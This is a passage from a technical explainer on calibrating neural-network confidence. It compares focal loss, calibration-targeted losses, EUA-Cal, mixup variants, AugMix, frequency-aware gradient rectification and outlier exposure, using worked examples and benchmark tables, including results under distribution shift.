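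Mukhoti and colleagues also relate focal loss to the entropy penalty. Let $q$ be the target distribution. For $\gamma \ge 1$, Bernoulli's inequality says that $(1-p_k)^\gamma \ge 1 - \gamma p_k$, and therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{focal}} \;\ge\; -\sum_k q_k \ln p_k \;-\; \gamma \sum_k q_k\,p_k\,|\ln p_k|$$

No $q_k$ exceeds 1, so the last sum is at most $H(p)$. The first sum is the cross-entropy, which equals $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ plus the entropy of the target. That entropy is never negative, which leaves

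$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{focal}} \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(q\|p) - \gamma H(p)$$

The right-hand side has the form of an entropy penalty with weight $\gamma$. Focal loss is an upper bound on this penalised objective, so minimising focal loss lowers the bound, but the bound is loose. In a two-class problem with 90% on the correct class and $\gamma = 3$, the focal loss is 0.0001 and the right-hand side is −0.87. The bound explains why focal loss favours flatter predictions but gives little indication of how much flatter they will be. *Geometric Insights into Focal Loss* (2024) gives another explanation, that the loss reduces the local sharpness of the likelihood with respect to the weights, assuming that training moves the weights only slightly.

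*On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves that the minimiser of focal loss picks the most probable class but gives the wrong probability for every $\gamma$ above zero, except in special cases such as complete certainty or an even split. The minimiser is underconfident whenever its top probability exceeds 50%. For example, in a two-class problem where the true probability is 95%, it gives about 84% with $\gamma = 1$ and 69% with $\gamma = 3$.

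Overconfidence is also possible, though the entropy bound gives no reason to expect it. Their theorem guarantees overconfidence only when the top class's score is very low, below about 8.5% for $\gamma = 3$. A top score that low requires at least 12 classes, so underconfidence is the usual concern.

Dividing each $p_k$ by $g(p_k,\gamma)$ and rescaling the results to add up to one corrects the bias exactly. Charoenphakdee and colleagues report that this kind of correction improved probability estimates on benchmark datasets. The correction assumes that training has reached the minimum of the expected loss. If a network's overfitting already offsets the bias, the correction would make the network overconfident again.

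Mukhoti and colleagues compared focal loss with other losses on several networks. They used $\gamma = 5$ for examples where the predicted probability of the correct class was below 0.2, and $\gamma = 3$ for the rest. They warn against values of 7 or more, because the loss is then nearly flat around a predicted probability of 0.5 and training fails. The table gives their results for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, as ECE in percentage points on in-distribution test images. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

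| Training loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.4 | 17.5 | 15.3 |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 3.0 | 7.8 | 15.2 |
| Brier score | 1.8 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| Focal loss | 1.6 | 4.5 | 1.8 |

Error rates barely differed on the two CIFAR sets. On Tiny-ImageNet, label smoothing turned overconfidence into underconfidence of about the same size, so it appears to have had no effect in that column. The temperature that best corrected the model afterwards was 1.4 with cross-entropy and 0.7 with smoothing, and a temperature below 1 raises confidence.

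The Brier score did almost as well as focal loss on the CIFAR datasets. Its gradient also shrinks quickly as the predicted probability of the correct class approaches 100%, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the shrinking gradient. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the result also suggests that a loss can provide this benefit and still have the true probabilities as its optimum.

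Focal loss can also overcorrect and leave a model underconfident. On movie reviews with two classes, ECE was 7.4 points with cross-entropy, 9.2 with focal loss using a varying $\gamma$, and 16.1 with $\gamma$ fixed at 3. The best temperatures after training for the two focal loss models were 0.7 and 0.5. Both are below 1, which is consistent with underconfidence.

Two later losses modify focal loss. Dual focal loss changes the factor to $(1 - p_y + p_j)^\gamma$, where $p_j$ is the largest probability among the classes ranked below the correct one. If the correct class has 60% and the next most likely class has 35%, the factor with $\gamma = 3$ is 0.42, compared with 0.06 under ordinary focal loss. The network therefore keeps learning to separate the two classes, which counteracts underconfidence. MaxEnt loss applies the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the flattest distribution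 that satisfies known constraints. Its constraints hold statistics of the predictions, such as their mean, to values computed from the training labels. These values can be wrong for a hospital where the disease is rarer than in the training data.

### The same penalty on shifted data

Suppose a ten-class network trained with $\alpha = 0.1$ gives every image the target confidence of 91%, while another trained with plain cross-entropy gives every image 99.9%. Both classify 99% of images correctly on the training distribution and 70% after a shift.

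| Training | Confidence | Gap at home (99% right) | Gap after the shift (70% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 99.9% | 0.9 points too high | 29.9 points too high |
| Label smoothing | 91% | 8 points too low | 21 points too high |

Smoothing moved both gaps down by 8.9 points, which improved calibration after the shift but worsened it at the original site. The gaps still differ by 29 points, exactly the drop in accuracy. Raising $\alpha$ to one third would set the confidence at 70% and remove the error after the shift, but the network would then be 29 points underconfident at the original site. To choose the right $\alpha$, the developer would have to know the accuracy at the new site before training.

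Real networks do better than this because their confidence varies from image to image and usually drops somewhat on damaged ones. A useful loss would make that drop match the drop in accuracy, but there is no reason to expect a constant penalty on confidence to do so.

Mukhoti and colleagues found that focal loss separated noisy images from clean ones better than cross-entropy did, and that label smoothing separated them worse. They measured how often a CIFAR-10 image with severe Gaussian noise received a higher entropy than a clean one. For a 110-layer network, the figure was 78% with cross-entropy, 72% with label smoothing and 85% with focal loss. For a wider network, it was 81%, 71% and 87%. These figures do not establish calibration under noise, because a model can be less sure of noisy images and still be far too sure of them. Label smoothing can also make a model worse at declining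 to answer the questions it would get wrong.

Results from Horowitz and Gal suggest that much of the in-distribution benefit is a simple rescaling of the logits. They tuned seven such training methods and plain cross-entropy under one protocol, selecting every setting by validation NLL. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, focal loss had a test NLL of 0.846, against 0.878 for cross-entropy. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, removed nearly all of this advantage, leaving 0.845 for focal loss and 0.849 for cross-entropy. Focal loss did worse than cross-entropy on tabular data. On Covertype, where the task is to predict forest type from map measurements, its NLL was 0.365 against 0.252, and temperature scaling closed only part of that gap. Roschewitz and colleagues tested several confidence penalties, with and without recalibration, on their eight datasets with realistic shifts.

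### Losses that measure miscalibration

A model can be trained to reduce calibration error directly, instead of with a blunt penalty that lowers confidence whether or not it is too high. However, expected calibration error (ECE) makes a poor training loss because it groups predictions into bins by confidence. A tiny change in confidence can move a prediction into another bin and make ECE jump, and gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly.

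The maximum mean calibration error (MMCE) replaces the bins with comparisons between pairs of predictions. Let $r_i$ be the confidence of prediction $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$\mathrm{MMCE}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(c_i - r_i)(c_j - r_j)\,k(r_i, r_j)$$

The function $k$ is close to 1 for two predictions with similar confidence and smaller when their confidences are further apart. In a calibrated model, the differences $c_i - r_i$ cancel among predictions of similar confidence, so the sum is near zero. Developers multiply MMCE by a weight and add it to the cross-entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues tried several weights and used 2.

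Soft-binned ECE assigns each prediction to several bins at once, with most of its weight in the nearest bin, so a small change in confidence shifts a little weight between bins. The rest of the formula is the same as in ECE.

The accuracy-versus-uncertainty loss sorts predictions into four groups according to whether they are right or wrong and certain or uncertain. It counts right-and-certain and wrong-and-uncertain predictions as good, and the other two groups as bad:

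$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AvU}} = \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{n_{\text{right, uncertain}} + n_{\text{wrong, certain}}}{n_{\text{right, certain}} + n_{\text{wrong, uncertain}}}\right)$$

Smooth weights replace the counts during training. A version called s-AvUC also softens the threshold between certain and uncertain. Unlike ECE, this loss rewards a model for separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so a model cannot minimise it by stating the base rate every time.

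All three losses need wrong predictions to discourage overconfidence, and a large network soon makes hardly any on its training set. Take 100 training images that the network classifies with 95% confidence. If it gets 90 right, the average of $c_i - r_i$ is $0.90 - 0.95 = -0.05$, and $\mathrm{MMCE}^2$ is about 0.0025. Lowering confidence reduces it. If the network gets all 100 right, the average is $+0.05$ and the penalty is the same, but now raising confidence reduces it. Soft-binned ECE reverses in the same way. With no wrong predictions to count, the accuracy-versus-uncertainty loss reaches its minimum when every prediction is certain. At 100% training accuracy, all three losses therefore push confidence up, as cross-entropy does.

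Mukhoti and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 350 passes through the data. By pass 300 it classified every training image correctly, yet over the last 50 passes it still moved images from lower confidence bins into the highest one. On CIFAR-10, MMCE gave a slightly higher ECE than cross-entropy for all four networks they compared (4.6 against 4.4 points for ResNet-50). On CIFAR-100 it lowered ECE for three of the four, but only by about 2 points, from between 15 and 21 with cross-entropy. It helped somewhat more on the movie reviews, where ECE fell from 7.4 to 5.0.

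Horowitz and Gal got similar results under equal tuning. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the NLL was 0.894 for MMCE, 0.876 for s-AvUC and 0.878 for cross-entropy. But MMCE gave the lowest NLL of all the methods, 0.203 against 0.225, in classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative. That experiment used a small classifier on top of a language model with frozen weights.

One way to keep the penalty informative is to compute it on labelled examples held out from training, but this leaves less data to train on. In *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead multiply the training accuracy by a factor below 1 to approximate accuracy on unseen data. They first train the whole network, then freeze everything except the final classifier and retrain that part with a random selection of its connections switched off.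 The share of connections left active depends on the difference between average confidence and the reduced accuracy. This correction is sensible when new data resemble the training data, but data from a new hospital, for example, would need a different factor, which can't be determined from the training set.

Horowitz and Gal penalise disagreement between the predictions for neighbouring training examples, meaning those the network represents similarly, without using whether the predictions are correct. They prove that averaging two neighbours' confidences reduces the calibration error only if the two errors differ by more than the true chances of being right do. If both predictions are ten points too confident, averaging leaves them ten points too confident, which limits how well the penalty can correct general overconfidence. On corrupted images, the penalty lowered both NLL and ECE relative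 to cross-entropy in four of five settings. When some training labels were wrong, ECE fell in all four conditions but NLL improved in only one.

### Anchoring a model to its earlier self

Xie and colleagues' method, early uncertainty anchored calibration (EUA-Cal), takes its signal from the network's own training history. It builds on their finding that models are best calibrated early in training, after which accuracy improves only slightly while ECE on validation data rises. Fine-tuning Llama3-8B on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, raised accuracy from 93.0% at an early step to 93.4%, but also raised ECE from 2.8 to 6.3 points. Qwen3-8B-Base gained 1.4 points of accuracy while its ECE rose from 2.4 to 3.1.

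Stopping at that early point would be simpler, but Mukhoti and colleagues found that choosing a cross-entropy model by its validation ECE led to significantly higher test error. It is also easy to stop too soon. A ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 was best calibrated after 60 of 200 passes, but after 40 it was less accurate and worse calibrated than at the end. EUA-Cal therefore keeps training and uses the early model only as a reference.

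First, the developer trains normally up to the chosen pass and saves a frozen copy of the network. For each training image $i$, the frozen copy supplies two distributions over the classes. One is its own prediction $e_i$. Xie and colleagues call the penalty for departing from it early prediction regularisation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EPR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}(e_i \,\|\, p_i)$$

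The other comes from the features, the internal representation that feeds the last layer. In the early model, images near the border between two clusters tend to have low confidence, and late in training such images almost disappear. To preserve this structure, the method computes a prototype $\mu_k$ for each class, which is the average of the early features $h_i$ of its images, scaled to equal length and weighted by the probability the early model gave the correct class. The similarity of an image to each prototype then yields a distribution:

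$$q_{ik} = \frac{e^{\cos(h_i,\mu_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\cos(h_i,\mu_j)/\tau}}$$

The scale $\tau$ is the value that minimises the NLL of these distributions on the training set. An image halfway between the cat and dog prototypes gets similar probabilities for both. Prototype structure regularisation penalises $\mathrm{KL}(q_i\|p_i)$, and the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{EPR}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{PSR}}$$

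with both weights between 0.1 and 0.3.

A little algebra shows how close this is to label smoothing. The KL divergence from a fixed distribution differs from a cross-entropy only by a constant, so the three terms add up to a single cross-entropy with the target

$$\frac{y_i + \lambda_1 e_i + \lambda_2 q_i}{1 + \lambda_1 + \lambda_2}$$

With both weights at 0.2, an image whose correct class had 98% probability in both early distributions gets a target of 99.4%, and one at 55% gets 87%. Label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ would give both images 91%. EUA-Cal thus lowers the target confidence most where the early model gave the correct class a low probability. The target is lowest, at $1/1.4$ or 71%, when both early distributions give the correct class zero probability.

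On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, EUA-Cal reduced ECE from 3.4 to 0.5 points without losing accuracy. Either penalty alone reduced it to about 0.8. With a late model as the reference, ECE was 2.1, which supports the claim that the early model's uncertainty matters and that matching just any earlier version is not enough. On Tiny-ImageNet, the early-prediction penalty alone lowered ECE from 5.5 to 2.5 and both penalties together lowered it to 1.4, but the prototype penalty alone raised it to 6.6.

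Xie and colleagues tested EUA-Cal on shifted images by training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and evaluating on the corrupted versions, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. They report that it had a lower ECE than most of the other methods at every severity, so some methods may have done as well or better. They show these results in plots but not in a table.

The language-model test gives firmer figures. Llama3-8B was fine-tuned on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested on three other sets. ARC-Challenge contains science questions that simple retrieval and word-matching programs fail to answer. SciQ covers similar school subjects, and CommonsenseQA asks about everyday situations. The comparison included evidential deep learning (EDL), in which a network outputs an amount of evidence for each class. It also included IB-EDL, a variant that limits excessive evidence. ECE is again in percentage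 points, with accuracy in brackets.

| Fine-tuning method | ARC-Challenge | SciQ | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 18.3 (79.8%) | 6.7 (92.4%) | 25.4 (72.1%) |
| Label smoothing | 18.7 (76.2%) | 5.0 (90.9%) | 21.8 (72.2%) |
| Focal loss | 16.3 (77.0%) | 5.5 (91.0%) | 19.5 (72.9%) |
| EDL | 13.3 (79.7%) | 2.3 (92.7%) | 18.4 (72.5%) |
| IB-EDL | 11.1 (79.8%) | 3.2 (92.4%) | 16.1 (72.2%) |
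| EUA-Cal | 9.3 (77.6%) | 2.5 (92.2%) | 12.5 (73.1%) |

EUA-Cal halved the ECE of ordinary fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. Label smoothing made no real difference on ARC-Challenge and a small difference on CommonsenseQA. EUA-Cal's improvement is larger than one would expect from a uniform cut in confidence, so its question-by-question targets probably carry over to new questions to some degree.

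The remaining calibration error is still large on CommonsenseQA, where the ECE of EUA-Cal was more than seven times the 1.7 points measured on new questions from ARC-Easy itself. If all of that error is overconfidence, the model's average confidence on CommonsenseQA is about 86% and its accuracy is 73%. The model was nearly as accurate on SciQ as on ARC-Easy, so the low ECE on SciQ is little evidence of how well the method works when accuracy drops sharply.

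EUA-Cal was not the best method in every test. EDL had a slightly lower ECE on SciQ, although the difference is well within the variation over three training runs. On ARC-Challenge, EUA-Cal was 2.2 points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning. In the tests without a shift, label smoothing had a lower ECE than EUA-Cal on ARC-Easy and SciQ with Llama3.1-8B, and focal loss had a lower ECE than EUA-Cal on ARC-Easy with Qwen3-8B-Base. The gains were also modest for unrelated inputs. Averaged over four pairs of image datasets, the chance of ranking an unrelated image as more uncertain than a familiar one was 1.3 points higher than with cross-entropy. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the method of Ni and colleagues wrongly accepted fewer unrelated images in both tests that used CIFAR-10 as the familiar set.

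Xie and colleagues, who developed EUA-Cal, produced all of these results, and their comparison may favour it. They gave label smoothing and focal loss one fixed setting each, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 2$, but chose their own method's weights from a range and its reference model to suit the dataset. For the language models, the reference was either the pre-trained model or one after 5 to 15 steps of fine-tuning. They chose it using validation questions from the original source, and the early model that is best calibrated there may not suit a new source.

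## Changing the training inputs: mixing, augmentation and outlier examples

Changing the training images, like penalising confidence, is a way to keep a network from memorising them. It can also add variety that one hospital or camera site does not supply. Developers can blend images, distort them, remove their fine detail, or add images that belong to none of the classes. However, they have to choose these changes before they know how the data will shift.

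### Mixup

Mixup trains a network on blends of two examples. It takes two training images $x_i$ and $x_j$ with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, draws a share $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and computes

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Suppose the first scan shows a tumour, the second is healthy, and $\lambda$ is 0.7. A pixel with brightness 200 in the first scan and 100 in the second gets brightness 170, and the target for the blend is 70% tumour and 30% healthy. If the network gives tumour a probability $p$, the cross-entropy is $-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$. This is lowest at $p = 0.7$, where it equals 0.61. At $p = 0.99$ it is 1.39, so enlarging the logits to push $p$ above 0.7 raises the loss on this blend.

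The share $\lambda$ comes from a Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution. (This $\alpha$ is not the smoothing weight of label smoothing.) With $\alpha = 1$, all shares are equally likely. A smaller $\alpha$ makes most blends nearly identical to one of the two originals. *mixup* (2017), which introduced the method, notes that it reduces to ordinary training as $\alpha$ approaches 0.

It is less obvious why training on blends should lower confidence on unblended images. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) shows that the mixup loss equals ordinary training on transformed examples with random noise added, where the noise averages zero. To see what the transformation does, call the image with the larger share the main image, and let $\theta$ be its average share. The rest of the blend comes from a random partner, which on average is the mean training image with the mean label. With $K$ equally common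 classes, the average target is therefore

$$\theta\,y + \frac{1-\theta}{K}$$

Label smoothing with a smoothing weight of $1-\theta$ would use the same target. But mixup also moves the image towards the mean, so a network can in principle have low confidence on blends and still have high confidence on clean images.

*On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect on calibration. The table combines its results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with the average targets from the formula.

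| Training | Average share of main image | Average target for its class | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixup | 100% | 100% | 95.1% | 2.3% |
| Mixup, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 84% | 86% | 96.2% | 1.9% |
| Mixup, $\alpha = 1$ | 75% | 78% | 96.0% | 10.0% |

The network was underconfident at $\alpha = 1$. It was right 96% of the time, so its average confidence must have been about 86%. On CIFAR-100, ECE similarly fell from 4.9% to 3.5% with $\alpha = 0.5$ and rose to 9.1% with $\alpha = 1$. Across the experiments, values between 0.2 and 0.4 gave the best calibration.

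Strong mixing causes underconfidence partly because a blend can land on or near a real image with a different label. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example with inputs −1, 0 and 1, whose correct outputs are 1, 0 and 1. Every blend of −1 and 1 has a target of 1, but an equal blend is the input 0, whose correct output is 0. A model that fits all three real examples perfectly therefore does not minimise the mixup loss.

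Mixup can also introduce bias without collisions. In another example from the same paper, one input is positive 25% of the time and another 75% of the time, and a logistic model that predicts exactly those probabilities again fails to minimise the mixup loss. The bias is tiny. If the two inputs are equally common, the best logistic model under mixup predicts 74.8% for the second input instead of 75%. Still, both examples count against a suggestion by Thulasidasan and colleagues that mixup improves calibration because training on endless new blends brings the network closer to the true probabilities.

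Their own ablation also indicates that adding new images is not enough to improve calibration. The benefit disappeared when they gave each blended image the full label of its main image, but it lasted when they blended the labels too. After 1,000 passes through the data, the training loss of ordinary networks had fallen to zero, while the mixup networks still had a substantial training loss and their calibration error showed no upward trend. Mixup also helped on three text datasets, where the researchers blended the numerical representations of words because blended text would be nonsense.

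This study's evidence on shifted data is thinner, since it tested only one network and one kind of noise. It added increasing amounts of random noise to images from STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. The ordinary network's confidence first fell and then rose as the images moved further from the training data, which fits the behaviour of ReLU networks described earlier. With mixup, confidence fell gradually, roughly in line with accuracy.

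### Variants that keep the clean labels

Deng-Bao Wang and colleagues argued in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) that mixup usually leaves a network with more calibration error after recalibration than ordinary training does. They blame the part of mixup that works like label smoothing. If it pulls the confidence of clear and doubtful images towards the same level, recalibrating with a single temperature cannot separate them. Their alternative, mixup inference in training (MIT), feeds blended images into the network, reconstructs from the outputs what the network would have produced for each unblended image, and applies ordinary cross-entropy to these reconstructed outputs with the original labels.

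RegMixup, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the clean images and adds the mixup loss as a second term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(x, y) + \eta\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y})$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy and $\eta$ is a weight. The first term keeps clean examples in the training, so developers can use a large $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 10$ the main image's average share is only 59%, so most blends look very different from clean images, and the network can learn low confidence on blends without losing confidence on clean images. The first term still rewards larger logits on clean images. Only the second term counteracts this, because scaling up all the logits would also make the network overconfident on the blends.

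Xie and colleagues included mixup and a version of MIT in their comparison. The table gives ECE in per cent. The results on the image sets are for ResNet-50, and those on the question sets are for Llama3-8B fine-tuned on ARC-Easy.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge (shifted) | CommonsenseQA (shifted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.4 | 9.2 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 18.3 | 25.4 |
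| Mixup | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 6.2 | 17.9 | 23.8 |
| MIT | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 16.8 | 21.8 |

MIT was clearly better than mixup only on CIFAR-100. Neither method helped the language model much on shifted questions, but they had barely helped on ARC-Easy itself, so the shift may not be the reason. With the same model fine-tuned and tested on ARC-Challenge, mixup reduced ECE from 17.2% to 10.5% and MIT to 6.5%.

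### AugMix

AugMix (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2020) distorts an image in several ways without changing its label. In its standard form, it runs the image through three chains of mild random operations, such as rotating, shearing or reducing the number of colours. It blends the three results with random weights, then blends that mixture with the original image. The blending keeps the result recognisable.

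For each training image, the network processes the original and two distorted versions, which gives three predictions $p$, $p'$ and $p''$ with average $m$. A consistency term penalises their disagreement:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p_y + \frac{w}{3}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}(p\|m) + \mathrm{KL}(p'\|m) + \mathrm{KL}(p''\|m)\Bigr]$$

Suppose the network gives tumour a probability of 95% on the original scan, and 70% and 60% on the distorted ones. The average is 75%, and the mean divergence of the three predictions from that average is 0.068. With the usual weight of $w = 12$, the consistency term is 0.82, while the cross-entropy on the original is only 0.05, so training mainly pulls the three predictions together.

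The consistency term is sensible if the distortions remove nothing the diagnosis depends on. If a distortion removes the shadow that marks a tumour, the network should be less confident, but the consistency term penalises it for lowering its confidence. Distortions that are safe for photographs of cars and dogs may not be safe for images of stained tissue, where colour carries information.

### Removing fine detail: frequency-aware gradient rectification

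Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* that shifts often change an image's fine detail, such as noise and texture, more than its broad shapes, so a network that relies on fine detail can be confident and wrong. Their method, FGR, removes fine detail from some training images and tries to limit the resulting harm to in-distribution calibration.

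In each pass through the data, FGR filters a small share of the training images, usually 5%, much as JPEG compression would. It divides each image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform to write each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It divides the strength of each pattern by an entry in a table, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and multiplies by the same entry. A pattern of strength 100 with a table entry of 300 becomes 0, because 100/300 rounds to 0, while a pattern of strength 420 with an entry of 50 becomes 400. Fine patterns tend to be weak and to have large table entries, so most of them vanish.

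Strong filtering makes the network underconfident on in-distribution images. FGR therefore computes two gradients at each step. The main gradient, $g_{\text{main}}$, comes from the dual focal loss on filtered and unfiltered images together. The calibration gradient, $g_{\text{cal}}$, comes from soft-binned ECE on unfiltered images only. Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient, so if the dot product of the two gradients is negative, a step that lowers the main loss raises the calibration loss. In that case FGR removes the conflicting part:

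$$g = g_{\text{main}} - \frac{g_{\text{main}}\cdot g_{\text{cal}}}{\|g_{\text{cal}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{cal}}$$

For a network with two weights, let $g_{\text{main}} = (4, -3)$ and $g_{\text{cal}} = (1, 2)$. Their dot product is −2, so a descent step of size 0.1 using the main gradient would raise the calibration loss by about 0.2. The formula gives $g = (4.4, -2.2)$, whose dot product with $g_{\text{cal}}$ is zero. If the original dot product is positive or zero, FGR leaves the main gradient unchanged.

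Zhang and colleagues prove that $g$ is the closest direction to the main gradient that does not raise the calibration loss to first order. For weights $\theta$ and a small step size $\eta$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}(\theta - \eta g) \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}(\theta) + O(\eta^2)$$

The leftover term shrinks with the square of the step size, so halving the step roughly quarters it. The developer also does not have to choose a weight to balance the two losses.

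In-distribution calibration can still get worse despite this guarantee. Each gradient comes from one batch of images, and the small leftover terms can add up over thousands of steps. More importantly, the calibration loss uses training images. Once a network classifies nearly all of those correctly, soft-binned ECE pushes confidence up, so the projection can preserve confidence that is too high for new images. On held-out CIFAR-100 images, all four networks in the study had a higher ECE with FGR than with dual focal loss alone (2.8% against 1.5% for ResNet-50), though all four had a lower ECE on CIFAR-10.

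The researchers conclude from their ablation that FGR needs both the filtering and the projection. Together, they lowered ResNet-50's ECE relative to dual focal loss alone, from 14.0% to about 7% on CIFAR-10-C, from 12.2% to 9.9% on CIFAR-100-C, and from 20.3% to 16.5% on the corrupted version of Tiny-ImageNet. Plain label smoothing did better on corrupted Tiny-ImageNet, at 14.0%. Replacing soft-binned ECE with the accuracy-versus-uncertainty loss gave an ECE of 6.5% on CIFAR-10-C but 6.1% on clean CIFAR-10, worse than the 4.2% of cross-entropy. The projection protects whichever calibration loss the developer chooses, which may not track ECE.

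In another experiment, they took a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy, froze everything except the last layer and applied FGR to that layer alone. ECE on CIFAR-10-C was 7.1%, almost the same as the 6.8% from full training. Filtering could not have changed which features the frozen layers extract, only how the last layer weighs them, so the explanation that FGR teaches a network to extract more stable features is at best incomplete. Applying FGR to only the last layer is still useful in practice because it took 0.29 hours on top of an existing model.

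The results on corrupted images call for some caution. JPEG compression is one of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, and FGR trains on something very similar. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked developers to avoid this kind of overlap, though a single corruption type can't explain the whole gain. In a separate test of batch sizes, Zhang and colleagues report an ECE on CIFAR-10-C of 12.2% at their default size of 128, and between 7.8% and 14.8% at other sizes. They do not name the network used in that test, but the spread suggests that the gain depends heavily on details of training.

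### What corrupted images predicted about natural shifts

In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, AugMix roughly halved ECE on CIFAR-10-C, from about 23% with cross-entropy to 11%. The table shows results on two WILDS datasets, with ECE before and after temperature scaling.

| Training | iWildCam accuracy | ECE | ECE, scaled | Camelyon17 accuracy | ECE | ECE, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
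| Cross-entropy | 77.5% | 15.0% | 3.6% | 86.8% | 12.2% | 6.2% |
| AugMix | 49.1% | 22.2% | 3.4% | 71.0% | 17.0% | 8.2% |
| Mixup | 75.9% | 3.5% | 3.9% | 88.3% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Dual focal loss | 73.5% | 7.0% | 3.6% | 88.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| FGR | 76.1% | 3.3% | 3.0% | 89.2% | 2.4% | 1.8% |

A developer who chose between cross-entropy and AugMix by their ECE on CIFAR-10-C would have picked AugMix, which did worse on both natural shifts. On iWildCam, AugMix's accuracy was 28 points lower than cross-entropy's. Its average confidence was only about 21 points lower (71% compared with 92%), assuming all of the calibration error is overconfidence.

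AugMix may have lost accuracy because its distortions destroy what matters in these images, such as a small animal in a large frame or the colour of a stain. The implementation may also be at fault, because the researchers used AugMix's default settings and trained for only 10 passes on iWildCam and 12 on Camelyon17. AugMix might have done much better with settings tuned to each dataset, so these figures are weak evidence against the method itself, though stronger evidence that settings that work on CIFAR-10-C can't simply be reused on other datasets.

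Mixup did well on both datasets, and the far more elaborate FGR beat it by only 0.2 points of ECE on each. On Camelyon17, dual focal loss alone accounts for nearly all of FGR's advantage over cross-entropy in ECE. However, FGR did much better on class-wise ECE, which checks the probabilities of each class separately, with 5.7% against 10.0% for dual focal loss. On FMoW, a WILDS dataset of satellite images from new years and regions, cross-entropy had an ECE of 41.9% and FGR still had 25.1%. FGR's gains were also limited on Office-Home, where the same household objects appear as photographs, artworks and clip art, so their shapes change as well as their texture.

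Temperature scaling removed most of the differences on iWildCam, where all five methods had an ECE between 3.0% and 3.9% after scaling. On Camelyon17, the gap between mixup and cross-entropy remained. The interpretation of these columns depends on which images were used to fit the temperature. Zhang and colleagues describe a validation set split off from the original training set, which for CIFAR means clean images. For WILDS, they also say they followed the official splits, which include validation images from hospitals and camera sites that appear in neither the training nor the test set. If they used such images, they fitted the temperature to shifted data, which would help explain why scaling cut the ECE of cross-entropy from 15.0% to 3.6% on iWildCam but only from 22.6% to 15.2% on CIFAR-10-C.

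### Outlier exposure

The methods so far start from images that have a correct class. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2019, adds unrelated inputs to the training data and teaches the network to give every class the same probability on them. With training examples $(x, y)$ and outliers $x'$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p_y(x) + \lambda\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k(x')\right)$$

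where $\lambda$ is now a weight. For an outlier and ten classes, the term in brackets is lowest when every class has 10%, and it is then $\ln 10$, or 2.30. If the network instead gives one class 91% and the others 1% each, the term is 4.15. The difference is $\mathrm{KL}(u\|p)$, the same penalty that label smoothing applies. Outlier exposure applies it in full to the outliers and not at all to the ordinary training images, so it need not make the network underconfident on the latter.

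Later variants replace the probabilities with an energy score:

$$E(x) = -\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged but changes the energy. For example, logits of 10 and 8 give the same 88% confidence as logits of 2 and 0, but the energies are −10.1 and −2.1. Training pushes the energy of ordinary images below one threshold and that of outliers above another, so developers can use energy as a separate signal for rejecting inputs. This does not by itself correct the predicted probabilities. A network whose energies meet both thresholds can still report 88% confidence on a class of images where it is right 60% of the time.

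Either way, the result depends on which outliers the developer chooses. If a chest X-ray model is trained with colour photographs as outliers, the network can minimise the outlier term just by detecting colour. It may then still give a confident diagnosis for a knee X-ray, which has no colour. If the outliers are too close to the real task, the network learns to be unsure about scans it could have diagnosed. Developers can also use unrelated inputs after training to fit a temperature, and they again have to choose how close those inputs should be to the real task.

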